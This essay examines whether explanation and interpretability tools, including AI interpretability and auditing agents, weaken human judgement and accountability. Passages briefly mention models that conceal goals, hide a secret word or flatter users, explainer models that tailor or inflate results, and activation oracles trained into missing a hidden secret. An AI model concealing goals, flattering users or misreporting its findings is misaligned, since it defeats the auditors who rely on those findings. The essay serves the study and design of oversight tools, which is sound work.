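# Whether automated tools for explaining deep learning displace human judgement and accountability

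## What the tools do and what the worry is

An explanation tool is software that produces an account of why a trained AI model gave an output, or of what some part of the model does. Developers use these tools to find faults in their models. Doctors, loan officers and others who act on a model's predictions may see an explanation beside each one. Many of the newer tools are themselves AI models. Critics think that people who are given an explanation trust it too much, check less and take less responsibility, and that over time they lose the skill and the desire to investigate for themselves.

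### Why nobody can read a trained network like code

A programmer who wants to know why an ordinary loan program refused someone can look in the code for the rule, which may be a line that refuses anyone whose income is below a set figure. A person wrote that line, and people can defend or change it.

A deep learning model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds them up and passes on a result. Programmers choose how the units are arranged and write a training procedure that adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs come close to the desired ones. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn.

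Training produces a file of numbers called weights, hundreds of billions of them in a large model. The owner can print any weight and follow the arithmetic for any input, but the arithmetic is not organized into reasons. Some units, or neurons, seem to stand for one thing a person could name. Others respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader, a property called polysemanticity, which Barez and colleagues discuss.

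Good test results do not show how a model works. MIT News' *How to tell if artificial intelligence is working the way we want* gives the example of a model that correctly labels a skin lesion as cancerous, but because of an unrelated mark that often appears in photographs of cancerous tissue. Such a model would do well on similar photographs but could miss cancers at a clinic whose photographs lack the mark.

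For a time, researchers inspected neural networks by hand, going through neurons one at a time. They found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Barez and colleagues consider this impractical at current model sizes and think some automation is necessary.

### Attribution methods

An attribution method scores how much each input (a pixel, a word, a field on a form) contributed to one output. Saliency maps do this for images by estimating how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, then colouring the picture accordingly. LIME makes many altered copies of a single case, records the model's output for each, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The weights are the scores. Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff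 among players, and treats the inputs as the players and the model's output as the payoff.

Suppose a model estimates an applicant's chance of repaying a loan from at most two facts: a steady job (A) and ten years at the same address (B). The output is 0.2 with neither fact, 0.5 with A alone, 0.4 with B alone, and 0.9 with both. How much of the rise from 0.2 to 0.9 is due to A depends on whether A is added before or after B, so the Shapley rule averages A's contribution over both orders.

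| Order of arrival | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Average (the Shapley score) | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The two scores and the starting 0.2 add up to 0.9. A alone adds 0.3 and B alone adds 0.2, which would bring the output to only 0.7. The remaining 0.2 appears only when both facts are present, and the rule splits it equally, 0.1 to each.

For any number of facts n, the score of fact i is

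φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of facts that leaves out i, and v(S) is the output when the model has only the facts in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the facts in S arrive before i. Lundberg and Lee used results from game theory to show that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of scores, only this one meets three conditions: the scores add up to the output, a missing fact scores zero, and a fact's score does not fall if the model changes so that the fact contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other facts.

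Most models cannot run when an input is missing, so SHAP treats an absent fact as unknown and averages the model's output over the values it might take. The 0.2 is the average output for an applicant about whom the model has no information, and "without A" means that the applicant's job is unknown, not that the applicant has no job.

Nobody can tell from such scores whether the model is right, because the 0.4 and the 0.3 would be the same whether or not the applicant later defaulted.

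The scores also don't show whether a model is fair. If long residence at one address is common in one ethnic group and rare in another, B may be a proxy for ethnicity, and its score of 0.3 would not reveal this. The scores also depend on which fields the analyst chooses to include. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) work out what happens when a third field, C, always matches B exactly, in the version of the method that uses known fields to infer unknown ones. Applying their formula to the loan example raises A's score from 0.40 to 0.43 and gives B and C 0.13 each, although the model's output has not changed for any applicant. If B were a protected characteristic and C a harmless-looking copy of it, a fairness audit of the same model would give B a score of 0.13 with C included and 0.3 without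 it.

The score is also a poor guide to what an applicant should do. Hiding A from the model when it already has B lowers the output by 0.5, not 0.4. Replacing the steady job with no job at all could lower it further, by an amount that can't be worked out from the four outputs. When an input is a quantity rather than a yes-or-no fact, even the sign of its score can mislead. Kumar and colleagues take a model with one input x and the output 2 − (x − 1)². The average output across the population is 0 and a person with x = 1 gets 2, so x has a score of +2. If that person concludes that more x is better and raises it to 2, the output falls to 1. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs a different tool, a counterfactual explanation, which looks for a change in the inputs that would flip the decision.

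### AI-written descriptions of internal parts

Even perfect input scores don't show what happens between input and output. Automated interpretability uses AI models to find, describe and check the internal parts of another model. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used the language model GPT-4 to write the descriptions, work that people had traditionally done. OpenAI released descriptions and scores for every neuron in the older model GPT-2, and called the descriptions imperfect.

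In outline, software first collects the passages of text on which a neuron responds most strongly. A language model reads them and writes a guess at what they have in common, for instance that they are all Python code for reading and writing files. A model given only this description then predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to new text. The correlation between the predicted and real responses is the description's score. Later systems often apply the same procedure to "features" instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a model's internal signals into simpler components, can extract millions of these features.

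Nobody can read millions of descriptions, so the score replaces much of the checking that a sceptical colleague would otherwise do, though a person may still look at a sample.

### Agents that investigate and audit

In that routine, people still decide which experiments to run. An interpretability agent is an AI model that takes over this decision as well. It chooses and runs experiments on another model, then reports its conclusions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) makes this distinction between language models that automate the analysis of experiments people have defined and agents that design the experiments and use the results to refine their hypotheses.

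*AnyBottle* (2026) reprints the instructions for one such agent, MAIA, which labels a visual concept inside an image model. The agent can retrieve the real images that activate the concept most, generate new images from a text prompt, edit images, and measure the response to each. The instructions recommend running small experiments, with one to three prompts or edits at a time, and revising the hypotheses after each result. When "confident", the agent should stop and return a description and a short label. If it hasn't stopped after 25 rounds, the software prompts it to conclude. A researcher who reads only the label doesn't see the experiments behind it and had no part in judging when the evidence was sufficient.

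Other agents audit a whole model. An audit checks a system, or the people who build it, against a stated standard and reports the result. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three auditing agents that the company built in 2025. The first investigates a model freely, using chat, training-data analysis and interpretability tools, for example to find a goal that the model conceals. The second designs, codes and runs a test for a behaviour that a researcher names, such as flattering the user. The third holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and produces transcripts of possible problems, which a person must then review.

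Anthropic automated audits for two reasons. First, audits take researchers a lot of time, and models may be arriving faster than people can examine them without help. Second, automation lets researchers measure whether an auditing method helps, because they can run many copies of an agent on the same practice audit, each starting from the same blank state. Human auditors cannot repeat a practice audit once they know the answer.

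### Terms that are easy to confuse

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed, and plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and who takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case. The judge cannot detect the problem by reading the explanation carefully, because checking it requires an understanding of the model that would have made the explanation unnecessary.

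Useful results do not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional tool that highlights random meaningful words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this tool, since highlighted punctuation would warn them of a bad output, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simple enough to read is an approximation, so the practical question is whether it is faithful enough for how someone uses it.

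Trust is also distinct from reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, meaning what a person does with the advice. A clerk can distrust a system and still have to use it. Over-reliance means following the system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. An agreement rate alone cannot show whether someone avoids both. If a model is right on 90 of 100 applications and an officer accepts all 100 outputs, the officer has a 100% agreement rate and gets 90% of the decisions right without having distinguished good advice from bad. False confidence is more trust in a model or tool than its reliability warrants. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated result and stop looking for evidence against it.

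Responsibility concerns who had the task and whose choices led to the outcome. Accountability is a duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences, such as a court, a regulator or an employer. A bank may have to justify refusing a customer even though no employee really made the decision, while the engineer whose choice of training data led to the refusal may never have to answer to anyone.

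### The argument in five steps

To see the critics' argument, suppose a bank gives its loan officers a model and, beside each output, a panel listing the main reasons for it.

1. The explanation is partial or wrong. The panel shows income and job history, while the output in fact depended heavily on postcode. Evidence for this step has to come from technical tests that compare explanations with the model itself, ideally a model in which researchers have planted the true answer beforehand.
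2. People trust it too much. The officer finds the listed reasons sensible and concludes that the model is sound. To show this, researchers need to measure people's confidence against the real reliability of the model or tool, and to compare people who see an explanation with similar people who do not.
3. They check less. The officer stops opening the payslips. What counts here is behaviour: which documents people open, how long they spend, how many wrong outputs they catch. Experiments can isolate the cause, and observation at work can show whether it happens under ordinary pressure.
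4. Responsibility shifts or blurs. A refused applicant complains; the officer points to the panel, the bank to the supplier, and the supplier to the officer, who had the final say. Experiments can show whom people blame. Who must actually answer is a matter of law and of the bank's own rules.
5. Motivation, skill and imagination decline. Some years on, the officer can no longer judge an application from the papers, does not much want to, and no longer wonders whether the model leaves out something that matters. Only repeated measurement over months or years can establish a decline, including how people perform once the tool is gone, with a comparison group that never had it.

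Each step can hold or fail independently of the others. A wrong explanation does little harm in an office where someone still reads the payslips. An accurate explanation of a bad model can also do harm, if the officer takes its accuracy as a sign that the model is good. Incomplete explanations can mislead as much as wrong ones. Barez and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a team that examines 30% of a model's computation, finds no mechanism for deception and comes to believe that the model is safe.

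Less checking is not in itself a fault. An officer who skips the payslips on easy cases and spends the time on hard ones may be using the tool well. The evidence therefore has to show that people stopped checking where a check would have caught a mistake. Much research on over-reliance and lost skill concerns AI advice given without explanations. Those results support the case against explanation tools only if there is reason to think that people treat an explanation as they treat a bare answer.

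## The arguments that explanation tools weaken judgement and accountability, and the replies

The case against explanation tools rests largely on reasoning that began in industrial control rooms, courts, and the study of how people interpret texts. Most of this reasoning assumes that somebody would have checked the model if the tool had not been there, which is true only in some workplaces.

### Automation and the skill to supervise it

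In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about the operators of automated industrial plants. Engineers had automated these plants partly because they considered people unreliable, but left people in the control room to handle whatever the machinery could not.

1. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate. The operator keeps two tasks, which are to watch the automatic system and to take over when it fails.
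2. Failures are unusual situations, so taking over requires more skill than the routine work did.
3. People keep a skill by using it, and automation removes the routine work in which they used it.

The more reliable the automation is, the less practice operators get, so they lose the skills that their remaining work demands. Bainbridge pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant can hide this problem because they, unlike their successors, learned the process by hand.

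Explanation tools complicate Bainbridge's argument because they add a second layer of automation. At the bank, the model takes over judging applications. If the loan officer forgets how to judge one, the model is the cause, and removing the panel of reasons would not restore the skill. The panel takes over a different task, working out why the model gave its output, which few loan officers could ever do. Some tools may even teach people new concepts. Bainbridge's argument applies more directly to researchers and auditors, who might otherwise trace a model's faults themselves but now read an agent's conclusion. It applies to the loan officer only if the panel itself makes the file seem not worth opening.

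Some evidence suggests that people are less attentive when the machine advising them is more reliable. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with AI advice. Recruiters whose AI was right 85% of the time did worse overall than those whose AI was right 75% of the time, and they spent less time and clicked less. This drop in effort during one task does not show that they lost skill. Experienced recruiters, who were more inclined to think for themselves, did better than others with the less accurate AI and worse with the more accurate one.

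### The appearance of accountability

Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, warn that current explanations may create an illusion of accountability while the true reasons for a decision escape scrutiny. They do not set the argument out in steps, but their examples suggest these:

1. A single output usually has several possible explanations, and no agreed standard picks out the best one.
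2. The organization that made the decision chooses which explanation to give.
3. The person who receives it, or a regulator, takes the existence of an explanation as a sign that the organization has accounted for the decision.

The organization can then look accountable without revealing anything that would embarrass it.

In one of their examples, a bank refuses a woman a loan. It tells her that the model would have approved her if she had earned more than $3,000, been in her job ten years longer and asked for $100,000 less. It doesn't tell her that the model would also have approved her if she had been a man. Both statements are true of the model, so the explanation she receives would pass a technical test of faithfulness. Martens and colleagues also note that approximate SHAP scores, calculated twice with different random seeds, can produce two different lists of important features, so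 a bank could repeat the calculation until it got a list it liked.

The claim that people take any explanation as a sign of accountability is the doubtful part of the argument. The paper's examples are hypothetical, and a refused applicant may be as suspicious of a tidy answer as of no answer. Martens and colleagues also describe the opposite failure, in which a credit officer cannot make sense of 20 SHAP scores and ignores a model that would have improved the bank's lending. They still regard explanations as vital, and support requiring developers to disclose the risks of their explanations to regulators in advance.

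How an explanation tool affects accountability depends largely on who operates it. The same software that lets a bank choose a flattering counterfactual would let a regulator with access to the model change the gender field and see whether the decision changes. This is one reason some people hope interpretability will make officials more accountable.

If explanations can mislead this much, perhaps institutions should drop them and require only that models be accurate. Several philosophers have defended a version of this view, especially for medicine, where doctors have long used treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands. Buijsman replies that even if all that matters is whether the final decision is right, an accurate model does not guarantee a right decision when a person has the last word. In a study by Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive.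 Those who worked alone were right 55.5% of the time. Those who could revise their answers after seeing the output of an AI that was right 86% of the time were right only 53.9% of the time, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements.

People can also rely too much on answers that come without explanations. In a study by Spatola that Buijsman describes, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Those who saw only its answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and they kept relying on it after its accuracy fell. So removing explanations does not reliably make people check the output. But Buijsman concedes that the usual displays, such as feature scores and counterfactuals, have shown little or no benefit in experiments. Explanations that researchers tailored to a task to make the output easier to check had more promising results.

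### Causes offered in place of reasons

An honest and accurate explanation of an act may still fail to justify it. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) draws on a distinction in the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In the paper's example, John suspects that he has a blood-borne disease. He gives blood because he knows that the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result, and he cannot be bothered to see his doctor. This explains why he gave blood but does not justify it, since a test at the doctor's would have told him the same thing without putting anyone at risk.

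An attribution method may accurately show that a loan applicant's postcode lowered their score, but no such method can settle whether a bank is allowed to refuse people loans because of where they live.

*Escaping the "Interpreter's Trap"*, a researcher's summary of a case study, applies a similar distinction to COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its argument has a moral part and an institutional part.

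1. A judge owes the defendant reasons that justify the decision and that another court can review.
2. An explanation tool supplies a technical cause, such as "prior arrests".
3. A judge who follows a high risk score can shelter behind the score and its technical cause. A judge who departs from it has to justify the departure personally, and takes the blame if the defendant reoffends.

Judges thus have an incentive to follow the score, and the defendant receives a cause instead of a reason. The researcher calls this "accountability washing". On this account, even a judge who distrusts the score may follow it because disagreement is risky, so better training in how the tool works would not solve the problem. A conceptual case study of one tool cannot establish how often judges behave this way. The researcher proposes using models simple enough to read directly, together with an effective right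 to contest the result.

Babic and colleagues conclude, more radically, that people affected by automated decisions need a right to a justification, not an explanation. In their view, a reliable model whose decisions can be justified deserves trust even if nobody can explain how it works, much as patients trust paracetamol. They also argue that transparency is not enough to earn trust, and imagine a simple, fully readable method of allocating donor organs that is fair except that it penalizes anyone who drives a red sports car. People who read the rule would rightly stop trusting it.

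They also imagine a queue of 100 people waiting for kidneys. The 50 Black patients are in their twenties and in good health, the 50 white patients are in their fifties and in poor health, and an algorithm puts all the white patients first. Tom, who is Black, is 57th. Anyone can see without SHAP scores that this queue is very hard to justify.

Tom's case is easy because the whole queue is visible. Suppose instead that the bank's model refuses an applicant because of her postcode, and that her income also happens to be low. The bank can cite her income, which is generally a sound reason to refuse a loan. But someone with the same income and a better postcode got the money, so her income doesn't explain this refusal. A regulator with thousands of cases might discover this from the pattern of outcomes, which is where Babic and colleagues would look, but the applicant can't see that pattern because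 she has only her own letter.

They compare their position to an appeal in a US federal court, where the appeal judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and does not try to discover what really motivated the trial judge. But even they accept that evidence of a bribe would be relevant. A trial judge has also given at least some reasons, whereas somebody has to write an opaque model's reasons after the decision.

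Buijsman argues that contesting a decision often requires an explanation. An applicant can correct a wrong salary figure if the bank discloses the data it used. But if she accepts the data and objects to what the bank inferred from it, she has to know the inference. The interpreter's trap is therefore a reason for institutions to ask for more than a technical explanation. It is a reason to do without one only if courts and banks in fact accept the technical explanation as a substitute for a justification.

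### Explanations that end the discussion

Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, approaches the problem through hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation. The paper mainly concerns language models that interpret texts in law, education and public debate, but one of the failures it describes, "false transparency", covers attribution displays and dashboards too. Restated as an argument:

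1. People go on questioning a decision while they think there is more to find out.
2. A long rationale or a detailed display looks like a full answer.
3. It may give no access to the points at which someone could challenge the decision: its assumptions, its evidence and the threshold it applied.

People then stop asking questions before they have what they need to judge. Razeghi expects people to scrutinize outputs even less as they see one fluent, plausible output after another. Razeghi also warns that organizations may present a system's built-in value choices as neutral expert judgement.

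A reader can easily tell whether a display lacks points of challenge by looking at it. At the bank, a coloured chart of 30 weighted factors may leave the officer no way to see which payslip the model used or how close the applicant came to approval. Two plain sentences giving the recorded salary, the cut-off and an address for corrections would reveal less about the model but be far easier to contest. The claim that people stop asking questions because of the chart is psychological, and Razeghi supports it with a conceptual argument, not an experiment.

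A harsher complaint is that simplified explanations never give real understanding. Babic and colleagues call LIME's output a rationalization. LIME approximates a model with a weighted sum, much as a straight line approximates part of a curve, and the sum that fits one applicant will not fit another.

However, many useful scientific models misdescribe their subject. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another. No such molecules exist, but the law predicts pressure and volume well under certain conditions, and students who learn it understand gases better. Biologists use a model of an infinite, asexually reproducing bat population to explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours. The false assumptions remove complications and make the long-run benefit of sharing easier to see. LIME's linear model can be useful in a similar way. Its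 developers described an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies. LIME's weighted sum was false as a description of the network, but it helped people discover that the network was responding to snow in the background.

So a simplified explanation can give understanding, and the comparison with physics suggests that it does so when people know that it is simplified and where it stops being accurate. Physicists know roughly where the ideal gas law breaks down, and nobody who uses it properly believes that molecules are points. A loan officer who sees a bar chart usually doesn't know that it describes a stand-in for the model, or how much an applicant can differ from this one before the stand-in becomes inaccurate.

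If understanding is the ability to use what one has learned, someone who understands the model should be better at predicting its output for a new applicant. Buijsman reports studies in which people who saw common kinds of explanation were no better at this. Simplified models may still provide understanding in principle, as the gas law does for a student, but the explanations in those studies did not do so for their users.

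### When AI does the explaining

Barez and colleagues list four risks of automated interpretability. The first is error propagation, since one model writes all the explanations and its systematic mistakes spread throughout them. Second, automation removes the sanity checks, specialist knowledge and scepticism that people bring. The third risk is automation bias. Language models may report mainly positive results or adjust an explanation to what the user seems to want, and the polished result may lead researchers to trust it too much. The fourth is feedback loops. If researchers use automated explanations to improve a model and then use that model to write more explanations, existing errors can become entrenched, and scores can rise without any gain in understanding.

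These risks all involve a loss of independence. Suppose an explainer is wrong about 10% of a model's features and a checker misses one error in ten. If the two err independently, about 1% of the features end up with an undetected wrong description. If the checker has the same blind spots as the explainer, the figure could be close to 10%, and the checker's approval would make people more confident in the descriptions without giving them any more evidence.

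The reply is that nobody could do this work by hand, so without automation most features in a large model would have no description. At five minutes each, a person would need more than 83,000 hours to describe a million features, or about 42 working years of 2,000 hours. Barez and colleagues do not regard automation as a complete replacement for human judgement in high-stakes decisions. The guardrails they propose include expert review of a random sample, for example 5%, which would still take about two working years for a million features.

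Specialists can also reach false conclusions without automation, even when they carefully reverse engineer a small network. Barez and colleagues describe research on small neural networks that had learned the mathematical operations of groups. In 2023 one team proposed an account of the algorithm the networks had learned. In 2024 another team argued that this account was incomplete and offered a different one, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete. In this case, though, other specialists doubted the published answer and re-examined the network, which critics of automation fear people will stop doing.

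One way to preserve human judgement is to design tools for experts who doubt a model's output. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda from January 2026, Barez imagines a family doctor who doubts an AI system's diagnostic suggestion and asks why the model made it. The system replies in medical terms that the model linked the patient's tiredness to iron deficiency, which is common at that age. The doctor knows that this assumption fails for a group the patient belongs to, and says so. An AI agent then finds the responsible parts of the model, compares ways of editing them, makes a permanent change and reports the side effects. Barez proposes to judge explanations by whether they help experts catch errors, not by whether users like them, so an explanation that makes someone trust a wrong answer counts as a failure.

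This answers much of the criticism. The doctor keeps exercising medical judgement and is invited to challenge the explanation, and the challenge has an effect. But the system is still only a proposal, and it relies on the doctor's existing expertise, just as Bainbridge's automated plants relied on operators who had learned by running plants manually. The doctor also has no independent way to check the agent's edit.

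Another example in the agenda shows how much depends on the expert. A patient has a cough and is out of breath after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. According to the explanation, the model gave too little weight to the flight and to jet lag, and the system offers to adjust the model for similar cases. Breathlessness after a long flight is a well-known warning sign of a blood clot in the lung, but neither the original answer nor the correction mentions this. Permanently adjusting the model to give jet lag more weight could endanger later patients.

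### When a tool replaces checking

An explanation tool can reduce the number of errors that people catch only if they were catching some before. In a hypothetical example, two loan offices use the same model, and each receives 100 wrong outputs. The errors are spread evenly across files, and officers notice 80% of those in the files they open. The panel of reasons exposes 10% of the errors that reading the files does not catch. The careful office opens 40% of files without the panel and 20% with it. The hurried office opens 5% without it and none with it.

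| Wrong outputs caught, out of 100 | Careful office | Hurried office |
|---|---|---|
| Without the panel | 32 | 4 |
| With the panel, by reading files | 16 | 0 |
| With the panel, by noticing odd reasons | 8 | 10 |
| With the panel, in total | 24 | 10 |

The figures are invented, but they show why the same tool can do harm in one office and good in another, even though people check less in both. The tool would neither help nor harm the careful office if its officers still opened about 31% of files. To detect such differences, a study has to measure how much checking declines, how many errors people caught before, and how many the explanation itself reveals.

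The division of work between people and AI also matters. Buijsman describes a health insurer that lets an AI system approve claims with high scores. Employees assess all other claims without AI assistance, so every refusal comes from a person who can give reasons for it. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, an AI system replaced one of the usual two radiologists, and the screening became more sensitive. The AI and the remaining radiologist read the images independently, so the radiologist could not rely on the AI's result, and a warning from either led to further tests.

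The inside of a large AI model is a harder case, because people did little checking there that a tool could replace. A tool may displace caution instead. A developer who knows that nobody has looked inside a model has a reason to test its behaviour more thoroughly or delay its release, and a catalogue of a million described features can make that reason seem weaker. Barez and colleagues warn that such confidence can be misplaced even after a team has examined the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behaviour, because features with harmless-sounding descriptions may still contribute to deception. They recommend that researchers state how much they examined. For example, researchers should write that they found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than that none exists.

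## Technical tests of whether automated explanations are true

Researchers can test whether an explanation is true without asking people whether they find it convincing. The strongest tests use a model that researchers already know something about, for instance that its weights are random or that another team planted a fault in it. The results bear on the first of the five steps, the claim that explanations are partial or wrong.

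### Scrambled networks and saliency maps

Developers of saliency maps often judged them by how they looked. If the map of a bird photograph highlighted the bird, the method seemed to work. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether such a map depends on the model at all.

One test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and redrew the saliency map after each step. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explained its learning should change. The other test shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network on them. That network could only memorize the labels. It got more than 95% of its training images right but did no better than guessing on new ones, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained network. If explanations stayed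 the same when diagnoses were assigned to CT scans at random, they could not have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

The simplest method, which uses only the gradient (the effect of a slight change in each pixel), passed. GradCAM, which draws a coarser map from one of the network's late layers, also passed. Guided backpropagation, which drops negative values as it traces the output back to the pixels, failed. Its maps barely changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training.

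Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, had a mixed result. After the network's top layers were randomized, the positive and negative scores no longer matched the originals, but the outline of the bird was still visible. An analyst who looked only at the map could have mistaken it for a sound explanation, even though the network no longer worked.

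*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenged the first test by showing that its results depend on the images and the task. When each image contained several objects and only one of them determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps differed clearly from those of a random network. It makes sense that the choice of images matters, because a photograph of a single bird contains little else for a map to outline. The 2018 failures therefore do not prove that guided backpropagation is always useless. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, treat the checks as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be uninformative for the task.

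### Methods that disagree

A developer who distrusts one attribution method can run a second, but the two may disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these tools at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One recalled two explanations of the same loan refusal, with a past bankruptcy counting towards refusal in one and against it in the other.

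The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. On a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven facts about a defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches or single pixels. LIME and SHAP, which scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and a smoothed version of the gradient, which scored pixels, had one of 0.001. The team also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, the practitioners either used a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to settle the conflict.

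Two explanation methods can disagree even when both are computed correctly. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model with one input x and the output 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ. Suppose x is a loan applicant's savings. The output is 0 at x = 0 and 0.993 at x = 1. The gradient at x = 1 is 0.034, so a method that uses the gradient gives savings a low score. Integrated gradients, measured from x = 0, gives savings a score of 0.993. The low score is correct because a little more money would barely change this applicant's output, and the high score is correct because having savings instead of none accounts for nearly all of it. A loan officer can't tell from a panel headed "main reasons" which of these two effects is being measured.

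The choice of starting point matters as much. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which the integrated gradients scores of most features changed sign when the starting point changed from zero to the average input. They also cite a proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. In their view, a score is meaningful only together with the assumptions behind it, and anyone who publishes scores should state those assumptions. Someone can also deliberately produce a misleading explanation while barely changing the model's prediction.

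Later work has found the same problem in newer systems. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features but ordered them differently. LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owned a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. The researchers also had a language model turn scores into written explanations. The four features they gave it accounted for 72% of the total score on average, so the model did not receive the features behind the other 28%.

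*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured how much SHAP and LIME scores change when a model receives numerical data, such as age, in ranges instead of exact values. Between 0.8% and 5.8% of the predictions flipped, but the SHAP scores changed materially in a large majority of cases. In all six conditions, SHAP's score for age changed by more than the random variation between repeated runs, while LIME's did in only two. These changes don't prove that the scores were wrong, because a model may use age differently when it receives it in ranges. Still, two banks whose models make nearly the same decisions could give the same applicant different reasons.

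When methods disagree, at least some readings of these scores must be mistaken, but the usual measures of faithfulness can't settle which, because a method that ranks highest on one often ranks lowest on another. Researchers can test a tool more directly by adding known shortcut words to the training text, confirming that the model relies on them, and checking whether the tool ranks those words near the top.

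### What a description's score measures

The score of an AI-written description is the correlation between a unit's real activity and the activity a second model predicts from the description. Suppose a unit responds to the names of two cities, but the description mentions only Paris.

| Word | They | left | Paris | for | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Predicted activity | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

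With a for real activity, p for predicted activity, and ā and p̄ for their averages, the correlation is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

The averages are 2.8 and 1.8. The numerator is 46.8 and the denominator is about 62.8, so the score is about 0.75. That looks respectable, even though the description misses one of the two words that trigger the unit.

The score also depends on the text used to test the description. If the sentence had been "They left Paris for lunch", with real activity of 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, the same description would have scored a perfect 1. A description can therefore look complete because nobody tested it on the passages where it fails.

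A stricter test, like the 2018 sanity checks, compares trained models with random ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to extract features from language models of many sizes and from copies with random weights. In many settings, descriptions of the random models' features scored about as well as those of the trained models' features. The likely reason is that even a random network reacts differently to different words, so one of its features can respond reliably to "Paris" and a description can correctly report this without revealing anything the model had learned. Heap and colleagues still consider the scores useful, and recommend routinely comparing them with scores from a random model.

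A good score also doesn't show what a unit does, because the second model predicts when the unit is active, and that activity may have no effect on the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this as a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim. If they can detect a concept in a network's activity, they may report that the network uses that concept in its computation. To test that claim, they have to change the activity and see whether the output changes.

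Some newer tools skip the search for units. An activation oracle is a language model that answers plain-language questions about another model's internal activity. Because it learns this skill from examples, it can learn to overlook things. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles trained on the activity of models that were hiding a secret word. This training made the oracles miss the concept they should have reported. An auditor who asked such an oracle about the secret and got no answer might conclude that the model had no secret.

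### An agent that repeats published research

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, by Haklay and colleagues, tests whether an agent can reach the conclusions that human experts published in six analyses of circuits. A circuit is the set of a network's parts that together carry out one task, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The experts had described what each part does. For example, they used the term "name movers" for attention heads (components that move information between words) that copy the right name to the end of the sentence.

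The agent, built on the language model Claude Opus 4.1, received 20 example sentences and the list of parts, and studied each part separately. In each round it read the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments, until it had a final description. For example, it could look at which words a head attended to, or replace a part's activity with its activity on a different sentence and see whether the answer changed. A second language model, GPT-5, then matched each description to one of the experts' descriptions.

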